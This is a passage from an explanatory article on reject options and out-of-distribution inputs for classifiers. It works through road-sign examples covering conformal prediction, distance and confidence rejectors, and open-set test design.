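If ε = 5%, half of the prediction sets have one label and none are empty, then 10% of the accepted predictions are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used incorrect or approximate formulas for this error rate. When the p-values come from a fixed calibration set, as they usually do in practice, the formula also needs a correction for the size of that set.

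Whether a yield sign produces an empty set depends on the nonconformity measure. Suppose the system compares the sign at 12 with 99 earlier signs of each class, and ε is 5%. If "unusual" means far from the class average, the p-value is 0.01 for both labels, so the set is empty and the system rejects the sign. If "unusual" means on the wrong side of the boundary or close to it, the p-value is 1 for "stop" and 0.01 for "lorries prohibited", so the system accepts "stop". Fischer and colleagues warn that a poor choice of measure gives results with no useful meaning. The coverage guarantee cannot reveal a poor choice, because it holds under either measure.

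### When new data differ from the calibration data

Both guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. Yield signs violate this assumption. Their true label isn't among the available ones, so every prediction set for them is wrong, and coverage is 0% instead of the guaranteed 95%. If 5% of inputs are yield signs and coverage is exactly 95% for the rest, the sets miss the true label 9.75% of the time instead of 5%.

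The certified thresholds have the same weakness. Gogulapati's entropy rule accepted 8,482 test images, and the classifier got 174 of them wrong. If the rule also accepted 264 images from new classes, the error rate would exceed the 5% target. The certificate would still be valid for images like those in the calibration set, but users would see more errors than it appears to allow.

Adding labelled unfamiliar inputs to the calibration set, in the proportion expected in use, would make the assumption hold again. In the opening example, selective risk is 5.7% at one threshold and 5.6% at the other, so with enough calibration data the method would certify neither threshold at a 5% target. The engineers would know about the problem, but they would need a better score to solve it. They would also have to know in advance which unfamiliar inputs to expect.

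A score learned from the classifier's errors has the same difficulty. Franc and colleagues proposed two methods that learn to rank inputs by their expected loss for any classifier, and proved that both find the right ranking as the training data grow. The proof applies to inputs from the same distribution as those data. If the training data contain no yield signs, the ranking can be optimal for the training distribution and still place yield signs among the safest inputs.

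### The case against distance rejectors

Distance rejectors discard many correct predictions. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target, Gogulapati's distance rule made 72 fewer errors than the entropy rule but gave 2,214 fewer correct answers. Klingspohn and colleagues found the same weakness in chemistry.

These tests contained only known classes, so they measured the drawbacks of a distance rejector but not its main benefit. Whether the benefit outweighs the drawbacks depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. The novelty detector in the opening example gave up 372 correct answers to avoid 248 errors, or 1.5 for each error. If only 50 of the 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, the same detector would give up 390 correct answers to avoid 32 errors, or about 12 for each error. That could still be worthwhile in a car, but probably not in a system that sorts holiday photographs.

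Another objection is that distance depends on the features. If the features make a new sign look like a known one, as may have happened with the 70 km/h sign, no distance threshold can separate the two. Engineers can partly address this by placing a separate rejector in front of the classifier. As Hendrickx and colleagues note, such a rejector works with any classifier and learns independently of it, so it can also use different features. But engineers still have to guess which features will distinguish objects they haven't seen.

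When a reject option combines confidence with distance, the method of combination matters. Gogulapati's logistic regression learned its weights from 76 errors, all on known classes. The weight on distance therefore reflects how well distance predicts those errors and does not depend on how well it detects new classes. A weighted sum also lets high confidence compensate for a large distance. CANARY also chose its weight using familiar images, and its gains over confidence were small.

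A simpler combination rejects an input if either rejector would. The system then rejects distant inputs even when the classifier's confidence is high, and engineers can set the distance threshold without using the classifier's errors. This lowers coverage because each rejector adds its own false alarms. Hendrickx and colleagues add that this rule doesn't show why the system rejected an input when both rejectors apply, which matters if ambiguous and novel inputs need different treatment.

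Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, compared nine ways to combine classifiers with components that reject predictions. Checking inputs before classification was a good choice if the system could tolerate more rejections. Recovery blocks, a design that passes a rejected input to another classifier, did better when accuracy mattered most. The second classifier can help with ambiguous inputs, but if it has only the same two classes as the first, it can't correctly label an input that belongs to neither, such as a yield sign.

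### Test sets with unknown classes

If the system in the opening example were tested only on familiar data, its error rate would fall from 2% to 1% as the threshold rose, while its error rate in use would stay above 5%. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore say that test data must include examples of the type of rejection under study.

The choice of measure also matters. In an earlier paper also titled *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues report the share of all errors that the system rejects and the share of rejections that are errors rather than correct answers. When Gogulapati's system rejected the 1,000 test images with the lowest confidence, 425 of them were among the classifier's 708 errors. The system therefore rejected 60% of the errors, and 42.5% of its rejections were errors.

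Suppose the classifier also receives 500 images of unknown classes and accepts 300 of them at the same threshold. The share of rejected images that it would have misclassified rises from 42.5% to 52%, which looks like an improvement, but selective risk roughly doubles, from 3.1% to 6.3%. A report on a reject option should therefore include selective risk on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

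Researchers usually get unfamiliar inputs by leaving classes out of training, as Grimmett and colleagues did with road signs. Khokhar and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to recognise three kinds of computer attack and is then given a fourth. The fourth attack is already in the researchers' data set, so it is new only to the classifier.

Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure of how open such a test is:

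openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

Target classes are those the system should identify. The road-sign experiment had two training classes, seven test classes and two target classes, so its openness was 33%. With only one new sign, it would have been 11%. Openness depends on the number of classes but not on their similarity, so a test with the yield sign and a test with the 70 km/h sign would have the same openness, even though the classifiers were most confident about the 70 km/h sign.
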